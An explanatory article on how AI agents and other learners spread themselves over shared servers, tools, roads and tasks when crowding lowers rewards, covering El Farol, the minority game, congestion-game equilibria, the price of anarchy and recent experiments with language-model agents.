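# How AI agents divide themselves among shared compute, tools and tasks when crowding lowers the reward

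## The basic situation and its terms

AI agents are programs that choose actions on someone's behalf, such as submitting computing jobs, calling search tools, booking slots or picking the next task from a list. Often many agents draw on the same limited supply. Each does better by choosing an option that few others choose, but none can see in advance what the others will choose. Game theorists call this a congestion game, a game in which an option's payoff depends only on how many players choose it. A pool is any resource with limited capacity that several agents can choose, such as a server, a tool or a queue of tasks. A crowding payoff is a reward that falls as more agents choose the same option.

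In a simple example, nine agents each have one job to finish and one round left before the deadline. Server A can process six jobs in that round, and server B can process two. The agents all choose a server at the same time. If a server gets more requests than it can process, it picks among them at random and rejects the rest. If all nine agents choose A, six jobs get done and B is idle. If seven choose A and two choose B, eight jobs get done, which is the maximum. With m requests to A and b requests to B, the number of completed jobs is min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

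Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, put language-model agents in this position. If eight of the nine agents are going to A, the ninth has a 6 in 9 chance of success if it joins them and is certain to succeed if it goes to B alone. B is therefore the better choice, as long as few others reason the same way. If all nine go to B, two jobs get done, seven fail, and A would have been the better choice.

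### The El Farol bar

In the standard form of the problem, from Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), 100 people decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. Each person decides without talking to the others and knows only how many came in past weeks. They go if they expect fewer than 60 people and otherwise stay home.

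Under these rules, a forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, however sophisticated the method behind it. As Arthur puts it, "If all believe few will go, all will go." Suppose everyone predicts that this week's attendance will match last week's, which was 35. All 100 people go. The next week everyone predicts 100 and nobody goes, and the week after that all 100 return. Attendance now averages 50, but every evening is either overcrowded or empty.

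Arthur's simulated agents avoided all making the same choice because their forecasts differed. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules (such as the same as last week, the average of the last four weeks, or the same as five weeks ago), gave each of 100 agents a random few, and had each agent act on whichever of its rules had been most accurate so far. Mean attendance always converged to 60. The rules in use kept changing, but on average about 40% of them predicted more than 60 and about 60% predicted fewer. This result depends on which rules the agents have. Arthur points out that if every rule could only predict attendance below 60, all 100 agents would turn up every time.

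Arthur also asked what would happen if all agents shared the same set of predictors, but he didn't answer the question. Under his rules, every agent would score those predictors against the same attendance figures and choose the same one, so the bar would be either full or empty. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) makes a similar point about the minority game, a simplified relative of El Farol in which the side with fewer players wins. Identical prediction strategies in that game lead to cycles or wasted capacity. AI agents that all run on one model could plausibly share predictors in this way.

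### Three ways a crowd lowers the reward

In the El Farol bar problem, the reward drops suddenly for every guest when attendance rises from 59 to 60. With other shared resources, the reward falls more gradually as more agents use them, and the rule for how it falls differs between resources.

Shared compute is often allocated by lottery. If n agents each request a job on a cluster with room for only c jobs, and n exceeds c, the scheduler picks c agents at random, so each has a c/n chance of getting a place. Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization*, studied an extreme version in which there are as many restaurants as labourers and each restaurant serves one lunch. When several labourers arrive at the same restaurant, one eats and the others go hungry, because walking to another would make them late for work.

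A search tool that many agents query at once may still serve them all, but more slowly. The crowding payoff is then a delay that grows with use. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, modelled such a delay with two identical roads. If n of N drivers take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. With 50 drivers split 47 to 3, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, but a driver who switched roads alone would take 26.4 minutes. That split is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

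Agents that take on the same task may split a fixed reward equally. Suppose a task pays a bounty of 12 and two agents are already working on it. A third would get 4, so it would do better to choose an untouched task with a bounty of 5. Wijewardena and Neely (2024), in *Multi-Player Resource-Sharing Games with Fair Reward Allocation*, write the payoff from a resource as W/S, where W is its reward and S is the number of players who chose it. Their examples are the data rate of a radio channel and the revenue of a market that several firms enter. They contrast these games with fair cost sharing, where players split a cost and so prefer that others join them.

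A lottery and an equal split can give the same expected reward. If n customers choose the same single lunch, worth u, each can expect u/n under either rule, but the lottery gives one customer the whole lunch and the others nothing.

The group's loss from crowding also depends on the rule, so a loss measured under one rule does not carry over to another. In a lottery or a split, nothing is lost at the crowded pool. Server A completes six jobs whether six or nine agents ask, and the loss is at server B, where nobody went. Under the delay rule, crowding slows everyone in the crowd. Average travel time in the two-road game is 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes, where p is the share of drivers on one of the roads, so a 60/40 split adds 1.6 minutes to the average compared with an even split, and a 90/10 split adds 25.6. At El Farol, one guest too many removes the benefit for everyone present.

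### Two kinds of learned agent

Arthur gave his agents ready-made forecasting rules. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training, which can mean two rather different things.

An agent that learns by reinforcement tries options and becomes more likely to repeat those that gave high payoffs. Its habits therefore reflect its past payoffs, which were affected by crowding from other agents that were also learning. How well this works depends on the settings. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes minority-game players who can coordinate optimally when their choices are moderately random, but who use the resource less efficiently than players who flip coins when their choices are highly random.

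A language-model agent reads the rewards as text in its prompt. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a bar with a threshold of 70% and a reward of 10 for an uncrowded evening, 1 for staying home and −2 for a crowded evening. It also says that going is usually the better choice. The agent must answer "bar" or "home" and give a reason of at most 12 words. The model answers from what it learned in pretraining, which may well have included discussions of the El Farol problem, but it need not have been trained on this bar's payoffs.

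A language-model agent does not necessarily remember its earlier choices. In the road experiment of Ezaki and colleagues, every choice was a separate call to the model, and an agent's only record of the past was its own routes and travel times from the previous five days, which the researchers wrote into the prompt. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) treats the reliance on pretraining as a gain in realism, because language models can bring in cultural context and social norms that older algorithmic agents lacked. This reliance also means that the wording of the prompt can affect the agents' choices, for example by recommending the bar, whereas the agents in Arthur's version received no such text.

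Some agents are partly fixed and partly adaptive. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used small language models without changing their weights, the numbers set by training. Each agent also had one adjustable number between 0 and 1 that set how far it followed or opposed its model's forecast of demand. In some versions of the experiment, that number changed in response to rewards.

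Agents that learned from text and agents that learned from payoffs can respond in opposite ways to the same information. When Ezaki and colleagues added reports of the previous day's travel times to the road game, agents built on a GPT model spread more evenly over the two roads, while simple programs that learned from travel times bunched together more.

### Public and private information

Public information is information that every agent in the group receives in the same form, while private information differs between agents. In the El Farol problem, past attendance is public, and each agent's small random set of forecasting rules is private. An agent's own record of successes and failures is also private, as is a random number drawn for it alone. A number printed in the prompts of all nine agents in a group is public, but if each prompt contains a different number, those numbers are private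 even if there is no need to keep them secret.

Experiments also differ in how much the agents know about the game. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) recasts El Farol as a group of agents requesting units of energy, bandwidth or computing power. Every agent knew the number of players and the capacity, while the agents in Johnson's experiment knew neither.

Public information can lead agents to make the same choice at the same time. In a control experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave 16 agents one job each and kept both servers running throughout, with six places at A and two at B in every round. Every agent saw how many requests each server had received, served and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, the 16 agents first went to A, the ten that A rejected then went to B, and the eight still unserved went back to A. The ten rejected agents also had private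 histories, but each history contained only the same failed request at A. When the request counts were hidden, most rejected agents tried A again, and the groups finished their jobs sooner.

### Measuring how well a group does

The groups that moved back and forth finished all 16 jobs by the deadline, but they took four rounds. Two would have been enough, because the two servers can together process eight jobs a round. In each of the first three rounds, one server had places free while the other turned agents away, and 10 of the 24 places in those rounds went unused.

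Researchers therefore use several measures. Overload occurs when demand for a pool exceeds its capacity in a given round, and it can be measured by how often this happens or by how large the excess is. Unused capacity is work a pool could have done if more agents had chosen it. Chakrabarti and colleagues track it through the fraction of restaurants that serve anyone on a given day. When a large number of customers choose at random, this fraction is about 0.63, so 37% of the restaurants are empty and 37% of the customers miss lunch. Averages such as mean travel time measure the outcome for the group as a whole. Mori and Johnson measure inequality by how much agents differ in the number of times they obtained the resource, and by the longest stretch an agent went without it.

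Three agents and a single place per round are enough to pull these measures apart. The table covers nine rounds under the lottery rule.

| What the agents do | Rounds with overload | Rounds with the place empty | Times each agent gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 0 | 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
| The same agent goes every round | 0 | 0 | 9, 0, 0 |
| Nobody goes | 0 | 9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| All three go every round | 9 | 0 | 3 each on average |
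| Each goes with probability 1/3 | 2.3 on average | 2.7 on average | 2.1 each on average |

An operator who counted only overloads would rate the group that does nothing as highly as the group that takes turns. One who also counted empty places would still miss the agent that keeps the resource to itself. When all three agents go every round, the place is always in use and the shares even out, so the overload does no harm if requests carry no penalty. Under El Farol's rule, the same behaviour would leave everyone worse off every time. The bottom row is Mori and Johnson's benchmark, in which each agent goes with probability C/N, capacity divided by the number of agents, and the chance of overload is 7/27, or about 26%.

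Real experiments produce such mixed scores too. Ezaki and colleagues put 15 language-model agents and 5 people on the two roads and gave everyone the same travel advice. The average trip took 71 minutes, much less than the average of about 96 in groups of agents alone, but the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

Johnson reports that, with one place for seven agents, those inclined to follow their model's forecast won 84.2% of rounds even though the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. The win rate is high largely because the payoff rule counts holding back in an overloaded round as a win, just like getting the resource in a round without overload. Only 8.5% of rounds were free of overload, so at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points must be wins from staying out. The win rate therefore reflects correct guesses much more than access to the resource. Agents can also fail to get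 the resource without adding to the overload count. Mori and Johnson found three cautious agents that went 100 rounds without obtaining it.

Simple game models make fairly definite predictions about how often pools overload in groups like these, how much capacity is wasted, and whether similar agents end up in different roles. The models assume that players know the payoffs or learn from them, and that they choose independently or follow different rules. Language-model agents can violate both assumptions at once, since they may have no training on the payoffs and may all be copies of one model with the same prompt. The evidence on these agents is recent, with much of it in preprints from 2026, and comes from a few research groups. One team in Tokyo ran both the server and the road experiments. The question is whether these predictions hold for learned agents and, where they fail, which assumption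 explains the failure.

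## What equilibrium models predict

Game theorists predict how players will spread over pools by looking for Nash equilibria, where no player gains by switching alone. With two pools, let f(m) be the payoff to each of m players at pool A, and g(b) the payoff to each of b players at pool B. A player who moves from A to B becomes one of b + 1 players there. When both pools are in use, the group is therefore in equilibrium if f(m) ≥ g(b + 1) and g(b) ≥ f(m + 1).

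These conditions describe a pure equilibrium, in which every player picks one option with certainty. In a mixed equilibrium, players randomize, and every option a player uses must give it the same expected payoff, or it would do better to drop the worse ones. A mixed equilibrium is symmetric if all players use the same probabilities. This symmetry makes it the natural prediction for identical agents that cannot communicate.

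In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a complete assignment at random from a list that the players know and tells each player only its own part. This is an equilibrium if each player does best by following its instruction when the others follow theirs, so the mediator does not need to enforce the instructions.

With thousands of players, adding or removing one barely changes a pool's payoff, so the conditions no longer need the "+ 1". John Wardrop stated the resulting condition for road traffic in 1952: all routes in use take equally long, and no unused route would be faster.

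### Why moves one at a time end in an equilibrium

Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every congestion game has at least one pure equilibrium. The proof rests on a potential, a single number that depends only on how many players are at each pool. For two pools it is

P(m, b) = f(1) + f(2) + … + f(m) + g(1) + g(2) + … + g(b).

Suppose one player moves from A to B. The sum loses its last A term, f(m), and gains a new B term, g(b + 1), so the potential changes by g(b + 1) − f(m), which is also the mover's gain. Every move that benefits the mover therefore raises the potential, and the group can never return to an earlier assignment, because the potential was lower there. There are finitely many assignments (512 for nine agents and two servers), so the moves must eventually stop. They can stop only where no player gains by moving, which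 is a pure equilibrium.

In the server example, an agent's payoff is its chance of finishing its job, so f(m) = min(1, 6/m) and g(b) = min(1, 2/b). The table gives the potential for the most important splits.

| Requests to A | Requests to B | Chance of a place at A | Chance of a place at B | Jobs completed | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.67 | – | 6 | 8.27 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 7 | 8.61 |
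| 7 | 2 | 0.86 | 1 | 8 | 8.86 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 8 | 8.67 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 7 | 8.17 |

If all nine agents start at A, the first to move to B raises its chance from 0.67 to 1, and the potential rises by the same 0.33. The second raises its chance from 0.75 to 1. A third would lower its chance from 0.86 to 0.67, so the moves stop with seven agents at A and two at B. If all nine start at B, they reach the same split after seven moves.

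The argument fails if agents move at the same time. If all nine agents at A go to B together, the potential falls from 8.27 to 4.66, although each would have gained by moving alone. The 16 agents in the control experiment of Ezaki and colleagues moved together in this way, going back and forth between the servers.

The argument also needs all players to get the same payoff from the same pool. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) drops this requirement, which suits agents whose data are stored closer to different servers. With two pools, one-at-a-time improvements still always come to an end, but with three pools they can cycle, even if every mover picks its best option. In the paper's example, each of three players avoids one pool and has a favourite among the other two, but would rather share its second choice than share its favourite. From some starting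 points, the players can make six moves, each an improvement for the mover, and end up where they began.

A pure equilibrium still exists in such games. Milchtaich also proved that the group almost surely reaches one if the next player to move is chosen at random and always picks a best option. But a pure equilibrium may not exist if there are more than two pools and players also differ in how much load they add to a pool, as large and small computing jobs do.

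Rosenthal's result also covers players who choose several resources at once, such as the links that make up a path through a network. Larger games can take a long time to reach an equilibrium. *Minimizing Rosenthal Potential in Multicast Games* (2013) notes that the number of moves can grow exponentially in one family of network games. The server game, by contrast, never needs more than seven moves, because every improving move brings the group closer to the same split.

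For infinitely many players, *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) defines the potential by integrating the delay on each resource from zero up to its load, then adding the results over all resources. Shifting a little traffic from a slower option to a faster one lowers this potential, so Wardrop's condition holds at its minimum. If delays never fall as use grows, the potential is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum, and a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Players who see only their own delays may still take a long time to reach equilibrium, or may never reach it.

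### Nine agents and two servers

The server game has only one pure equilibrium split, with seven agents at A and two at B. An agent at A has a 6/7 chance of a place, which would fall to 2/3 if it moved to B and became one of three agents there. An agent at B is certain of a place, and its chance would fall to 6/8 if it moved to A. If eight or nine agents are at A, any of them could move to B and be certain of a place. If six or fewer are at A, at least three are competing for B's two places, and any of those could raise its chance to at least 6/7 by moving to A. No agent skips the round, since a request carries no penalty and may succeed.

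The game has 36 pure equilibria, one for each way to choose which two of the nine agents go to B. In each of them, the agents complete eight jobs, the maximum. They also complete eight jobs with six agents at A and three at B, but that split isn't an equilibrium, because any one of the agents at B would do better by switching to A. If all nine agents choose A, they complete only six jobs, and that isn't an equilibrium either.

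Identical agents that choose simultaneously cannot pick one of the 36 assignments together. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent chooses A with the same probability p. For any one agent, the number k of the other eight who choose A follows a binomial distribution. That agent's chance of a place is the average of min(1, 6/(k + 1)) if it chooses A and the average of min(1, 2/(9 − k)) if it chooses B. At p = 1, the chances are 0.67 at A and 1 at B. As p falls, the chance rises at A and falls at B. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that the two are equal at p ≈ 0.811, where each agent has a 0.810 chance at either server. The nine agents then complete 7.29 jobs on average.

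The 0.71 jobs are lost because the split of requests varies from round to round. The average split is close to seven and two, but B gets no requests in about 15% of rounds and only one in another 32%. All eight jobs get done in about 46% of rounds.

A designer who could set p for all agents would choose about 0.741, which is below the equilibrium value and maximizes the expected number of completed jobs at 7.40. This maximum is the independent-choice benchmark, the best expected group result when all agents choose independently with the same probability. Fewer jobs are expected at equilibrium because an agent benefits from getting a place even if it takes that place from another agent, whereas the group benefits only if the request fills a place that would otherwise stay empty. At the benchmark, one more request has about a 34% chance of filling an otherwise empty place at either server.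 But an agent's own chance of success is 86% at A and 71% at B, so every agent would prefer to choose A more often.

A mediator could do better than both by picking one of the 36 assignments at random and telling each agent only which server to use. An agent sent to A knows that six others will go there and two will go to B, so it has a 6/7 chance of getting a place if it obeys and 2/3 if it switches. An agent sent to B is certain of a place. Every agent does best by obeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Eight jobs get done every time, and before the draw each agent has an 8/9 chance of a place, compared with 0.81 in the mixed equilibrium. Independent random choices cannot achieve this because they don't fix how many agents go to each server. As Ezaki and colleagues note, completing eight jobs reliably requires coordinated roles, another decision with feedback, or assignments with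 negative dependence, in which sending one agent to B makes it less likely that another goes there.

### Dividing a reward in proportion to pool size

When a pool has more requests than places, a lottery gives each agent the same average reward as an equal split, so the same calculation covers both. Each of n agents at a pool with reward W receives W/n on average. If the group is large, all pools in use must give the same payoff v at equilibrium, so n = W/v and the number of agents at a pool is proportional to its reward.

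If agents share each pool equally, ten agents with pools worth 60, 30 and 10 should split six, three and one, and each then receives 10. No agent gains by moving to another pool: it would get 60/7 ≈ 8.6 at the largest, 30/4 = 7.5 at the middle one or 10/2 = 5 at the smallest.

Ecologists call this pattern the ideal free distribution, a term Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas (1969) used for animals choosing habitats. "Ideal" means that the animals know the quality of every patch, and "free" means that they can enter any patch on equal terms with those already there. Milchtaich treats the distribution as a Nash equilibrium and cites a 1979 experiment in which six sticklebacks were fed at different rates at the two ends of a tank. On average, the fish divided themselves between the two halves in proportion to the food supply, so none could have eaten more by switching.

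The proportional rule is less accurate when there are few agents. If seven agents face the same three pools, five choose the largest and get 12 each, while two choose the middle one and get 15 each. The smallest pool stays empty because an agent that moved there would get 10, less than any agent already receives.

The prediction is also less accurate when agents randomize. If each of ten agents independently chooses among the pools with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average number of agents in each pool matches the prediction, but the smallest pool is empty in about 35% of rounds. An agent choosing the smallest pool would have an expected reward of about 6.5, compared with almost 10 in the largest, because others sometimes share the smallest pool. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, agents therefore choose the smallest pool less than 10% of the time.

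Randomness does much less damage when the group and the pools are large. Multiplying the nine-agent game by 100 gives 900 agents and servers with 600 and 200 places. Wardrop's condition then gives 675 requests to A and 225 to B, with an 8/9 chance of a place at each. If every agent picks A independently with probability 0.75, the numbers typically vary by about 13 either way. Both servers normally still have more requests than places, and on average less than one of the 800 places goes unused.

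### Many pools with one place each

Adding agents does not help in the same way if every pool stays small. The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem has N customers and N restaurants, each serving one lunch. Because the restaurants are equally good, each customer chooses any given one with probability 1/N in the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

The chance that a particular customer avoids a particular restaurant is 1 − 1/N, and the chance that all N customers avoid it is (1 − 1/N)^N. With ten restaurants this is 0.349, and with 100 it is 0.366. As N grows, it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368. The fraction of restaurants that serve someone therefore approaches 1 − 1/e, which is the 0.63 given earlier. In a large city, about 37% of restaurants get exactly one customer, and about 26% get two or more and turn away all but one.

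Doubling the number of customers fills more of the restaurants but leaves a larger share of customers hungry. With two customers per restaurant, a fraction 1 − 1/e² ≈ 0.86 of the restaurants is in use, and only 43% of the customers eat. For AI agents, this would correspond to every agent picking at random from a long list of tasks that each need one worker.

Any assignment that sends each customer to a different restaurant is a pure equilibrium, since everyone eats and nobody can do better by switching. With ten customers and ten restaurants, there are 3,628,800 such assignments, and the customers have no obvious reason to settle on any one of them. A central organizer could solve the problem on the first day by numbering the customers, sending each to the restaurant with the same number, and having everyone move on by one restaurant each day.

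### When an equilibrium is inefficient

In the server and restaurant games, the pure equilibria are also the best outcomes for the group, but this is not true of congestion games in general. The price of anarchy measures the gap by dividing the group's total cost in the worst equilibrium by its lowest possible total cost. For rewards, it is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good for the group as the best possible outcome.

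Suppose many agents can use either of two search tools. The slow one always takes 60 seconds. The fast one takes 60x seconds, where x is the share of agents using it. The fast tool is never slower than the slow one, so in equilibrium all agents use it and wait 60 seconds. If half of them used the slow tool, that half would still wait 60 seconds, but the other half would wait only 30, so the average would be 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45 = 4/3.

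Rosenthal's potential explains this loss. The average delay is 60(1 − x) + 60x² seconds, which is lowest at x = 1/2. The potential is 60(1 − x) + 30x², because integrating the delay halves the last term, and it is lowest at x = 1. Selfish moves minimize the potential, which does not fully include the delay each user causes for others. With a toll equal to that delay, selfish moves would minimize the average delay.

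*How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) proved that the worst possible price of anarchy is 4/3 in networks where delays rise linearly with traffic. With steeper delays there is no such limit, but the total delay of selfish traffic still never exceeds that of twice as much traffic routed optimally. Adding capacity can therefore sometimes make up for a lack of coordination. The two identical roads from the previous section have a price of anarchy of 1, since an even split is both the equilibrium and the best outcome.

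Equal splitting of rewards can also lead too many agents to choose the same pool. Suppose ten agents can choose a pool worth 10 or any of nine pools worth 0.99 each. If all ten choose the large pool, each gets 1, which is slightly more than any of them could get by moving. This is an equilibrium with a total reward of 10. If nine of them each moved to a different small pool, the total would be 18.91. Each of the nine would lose only 0.01 and the tenth would gain 9, but the nine have no incentive to move because each gets more by staying.

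The price of anarchy depends on which equilibria it includes. For the nine agents, it is 1 if only pure equilibria count and at least 8/7.29 ≈ 1.10 if mixed equilibria count too. For a large restaurant game, the two values are 1 and at least 1.58.

The difference is much greater at the El Farol bar. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* sets the payoffs at 10 for an uncrowded evening at the bar, −2 for a crowded one and 1 for staying home. In equilibrium, agents that randomize must expect the same payoff from going as from staying home. If q is the chance of an uncrowded evening, 10q − 2(1 − q) = 1, so q = 1/4. Someone who goes therefore finds the bar crowded three times out of four, and the group is no better off on average than if everyone stayed home. In a pure equilibrium, the bar is as full as it can be without becoming crowded, and the average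 payoff is about 7.

### What the models assume

The predictions depend on what agents know and how they choose, and the requirements are stricter for some than for others.

| Prediction | What the agents must know | How they must choose | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium, reached by single moves | The payoff they would get at each pool after moving | One at a time, always for a higher payoff | Which agents end up at which pool |
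| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | Capacities, the number of agents, and the others' probabilities | Independently, with exactly the equilibrium probabilities | Who goes where in each round, and how many |
| Independent-choice benchmark | The probability that a designer has set | Independently, even if another probability would pay them more | Who goes where in each round, and how many |
| Correlated equilibrium | Their own instruction and the list of possible assignments | By following the instruction | Who supplies the mediator and the list |
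| Wardrop's condition | The current payoff at every pool | For the highest payoff, as one of very many | Which agents make up each pool's share |

The assumption that agents know the conditions they face is often the first to fail. Ezaki and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for agents who know both capacities and know that nine agents remain. But the agents' prompts gave the original number, 16, and the capacity report still listed server A at zero, although a record of one successful request showed that A was working again. The agents might have been choosing sensibly given this information, so a result far from the calculated 7.29 jobs doesn't by itself show that they respond badly to incentives.

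In the mixed equilibrium, an agent has no reason to choose A with probability 0.811 in particular. If the other eight agents do so, the ninth does equally well with A, B or any mixture of the two, yet the equilibrium requires all nine to choose 0.811. In a pure equilibrium of the server game, an agent that moves loses at least 0.19 of its chance of success. The seven-and-two split is therefore the more convincing prediction for agents that play repeatedly and can adjust one at a time, while the mixed equilibrium fits strangers who meet once.

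Independence is harder to interpret when the agents are copies of one program. Two copies that receive the same prompt and draw their answers separately are statistically independent, and the theory allows for them. But the probability they share comes from training and may not be close to 0.811 or 0.741. If their choices are fully deterministic, all nine go to the same server, and the group completes six jobs or two, depending on the server.

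None of these models predicts which agents take which role. The potential argument guarantees that two of the nine agents will end up at B, where each is certain of a place, and seven at A, where each has a 6/7 chance of one. If all nine start at A, the two at B are whichever agents moved first. The equilibrium conditions are the same for all 36 possible assignments, so predicting what individual agents do requires other information, such as the order of moves, differences between the agents, or what each has learned from earlier rounds.

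## How agents that learn from reward sort themselves

In Arthur's simulation of the El Farol bar, average attendance settled at 60 although no agent was aiming for that number. Arthur explains that if 70% of the forecasting rules in use predicted more than 60 visitors for a long time, only about 30 people would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then become the most accurate, more agents would act on them, and attendance would rise. Regular cycles disappeared for a similar reason. If many agents expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks earlier, they stayed home and broke the pattern.

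In the El Farol game, average attendance converges to the bar's capacity. Challet, Marsili and Ottino (2003), in *Shedding light on El Farol*, call this convergence "trivial" and say that it requires no intelligence. Zambrano (2004) worked out the game's mixed equilibria and connected them analytically with the attendance in Arthur's simulation. But average attendance can match capacity even when weekly attendance swings widely, and the average doesn't show whether the same people come every week.

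### The minority game as an algorithm

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang (1997) reduced the El Farol problem to a choice between two equal sides, A and B. In each round, an odd number of players, N, choose a side, and each player on the less crowded side wins a point. The players then learn which side won but not by how much.

The memory, M, is the number of past winners that players take into account. If M = 2, there are four possible histories. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each history, such as these two:

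| Last two winning sides | Choice in table 1 | Choice in table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | B | A |
| A, then B | A | A |
| B, then A | A | B |
| B, then B | B | B |

The game works as follows:

1. Before the first round, each player draws a few tables at random and keeps them for the whole game.
2. In each round, every player picks its table with the most virtual points, looks up the current history and goes to the side given there.
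3. Each player on the less crowded side wins a real point.
4. Every table that gave the winning side gains a virtual point, even if its owner used a different table.
5. The winning side is added to the history, and the oldest entry drops out.

Suppose a player holds both tables, with 12 virtual points for table 1 and 11 for table 2. If B won two rounds ago and A won the last one, the player follows table 1 and chooses A. If B then wins, table 2 gains a point and both tables have 12.

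There are 2^(2^M) possible tables, which is 16 for M = 2, 256 for M = 3 and more than four billion for M = 5. Players with short memories therefore often hold the same or similar tables, while players with long memories rarely do.

Attendance at A averages N/2 by symmetry, so researchers measure waste by the variance of attendance, σ², the average squared distance from N/2. They usually divide it by N to compare groups of different sizes. If all players flip coins, σ²/N = 0.25. With 101 players, attendance is typically about five away from an even split, and between 46 and 47 players win per round on average, out of a possible 50.

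### Herding, coordination and near-random play

The result depends mainly on z = 2^M/N, the number of possible histories divided by the number of players. The table shows three cases for 101 players with two lookup tables each.

| Memory | Possible histories | z | Variance of attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | Well above the coin-flip value |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | Near its minimum, well below the coin-flip value |
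| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | Close to the coin-flip value |

At low z, players herd, and *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, by Ho, Man and colleagues, describes how. Suppose A wins after a certain history. All tables that gave A for that history gain a point, so more players use them the next time that history comes up. Too many then choose A, and B wins. The typical distance from an even split grows in proportion to N, whereas it would grow only with the square root of N if players chose by coin flip.

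Coordination is best near a critical value of z, which is about 0.34 when each player has two tables. According to *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space*, the number of histories at that point is of the same order as the number of players. Each table has an opposite that gives the other side for every history. If similar numbers of players use a table and its opposite, their choices cancel out and attendance stays near N/2.

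At high z, there are so many possible tables that the players' choices are almost unrelated. Attendance then varies about as much as it would if everyone flipped a coin.

Challet and Zhang originally took longer memory as a sign of greater intelligence. In groups of 1,001 players, they found that attendance varied less as memory increased from 6 to 8 to 10. But the effect of memory depends on the size of the group. A memory of 5 is close to ideal for 101 players with two tables each, but for 1,001 players it gives z = 0.03, a value at which they herd.

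Some players also stop adapting, and Challet and Marsili (2000), in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, call them "frozen". Above the critical value, the share of frozen players falls as z rises. A frozen player can still switch sides, because its table may send it to A after one history and to B after another. Challet and Zhang found that players who switched tables more often tended to win less.

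### Invented histories

Players in this game can coordinate using a made-up history, as long as they all see the same one. Cavagna (1999), in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, replaced the real history in each round with a random one that all players saw, and left the rest of the game unchanged. With 101 players, the variance followed the same curve as with the real history, including the minimum near the critical value. When each player saw a different random history, the group did no better than if everyone had flipped coins, whatever the memory length or the number of tables.

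The history works here as a common signal that all players use to pick a row of their tables. Over many rounds, players can adapt to how the others behave when that signal appears, even if the signal is false. If each player sees a different signal, the others' behaviour is unrelated to the signal that player sees, so there is no pattern to adapt to.

Challet and Marsili later qualified the result, finding that real and invented histories gave the same variance below the critical value but that real ones gave a lower variance above it. In that range, some real histories come up more often than others, which reduces the effective number of histories and so the effective value of z.

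Ho and colleagues simulated groups of up to 3,232 players and found a difference at low z as well. When z was below about 0.2, real histories gave a higher variance than invented ones, and the gap widened as the group grew. Real histories tend to make the tables' scores equal again at regular intervals, so players are less likely to stick with one table. In groups of 101, differences between runs had hidden this effect. Cavagna's main point largely holds, because the groups go through the same three regimes with invented histories, but the variance is not always the same.

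### Regulars and absentees in market entry games

In a market entry game, each agent either enters a market or stays out. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, use a payoff of v for staying out and v + r(c − m) for entering, where m is the number of entrants, c is the capacity and r is the amount by which each additional entrant lowers the payoff. Suppose there are six agents, with v = 10, r = 2 and c = 2.5. Two entrants would get 11 each, and a third would reduce that to 9, which is less than the 10 for staying out, so in a pure equilibrium two agents enter and four stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent enters with probability (c − 1)/(N − 1) = 0.3, where N is the number of agents.

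Duffy and Hopkins analyse two learning rules. Under simple reinforcement, an agent keeps a score for each option and adds whatever it earns to the score of the option it chose. The probability that it chooses an option is proportional to that option's score. If entering and staying out both have a score of 20, and the agent enters and earns 11, its chance of entering next time rises from 50% to 31/51, or about 61%.

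Under hypothetical reinforcement, the agent also adds what it would have earned from the other option to that option's score. If two others entered while it stayed out, it adds 9 to the score for entering, because it would have been the third entrant. To do this, the agent must know the payoff rule and the number of entrants. Unlike the virtual points in the minority game, this calculation includes the agent's own effect on crowding. In that game, if 50 players are at A and 51 at B, a table that would have moved a player from B to A gains a point, even though that move would have made A the losing side.

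Both rules lead to sorting, in which agents that start out similar settle into different choices. For simple reinforcement, Duffy and Hopkins prove that play converges to a pure equilibrium with probability one, except for special values of c such as whole numbers. Under hypothetical reinforcement, each agent always keeps some chance of making either choice, so its habits never become completely fixed.

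The mixed equilibrium is unstable because small differences between agents grow. Suppose one of the six agents enters with probability 0.4 while the others stay at 0.3. For each of the others, entering now yields 0.2 less reward on average than staying out, so they enter less often. This raises the average reward from entering for the agent that already enters most, and the gap widens.

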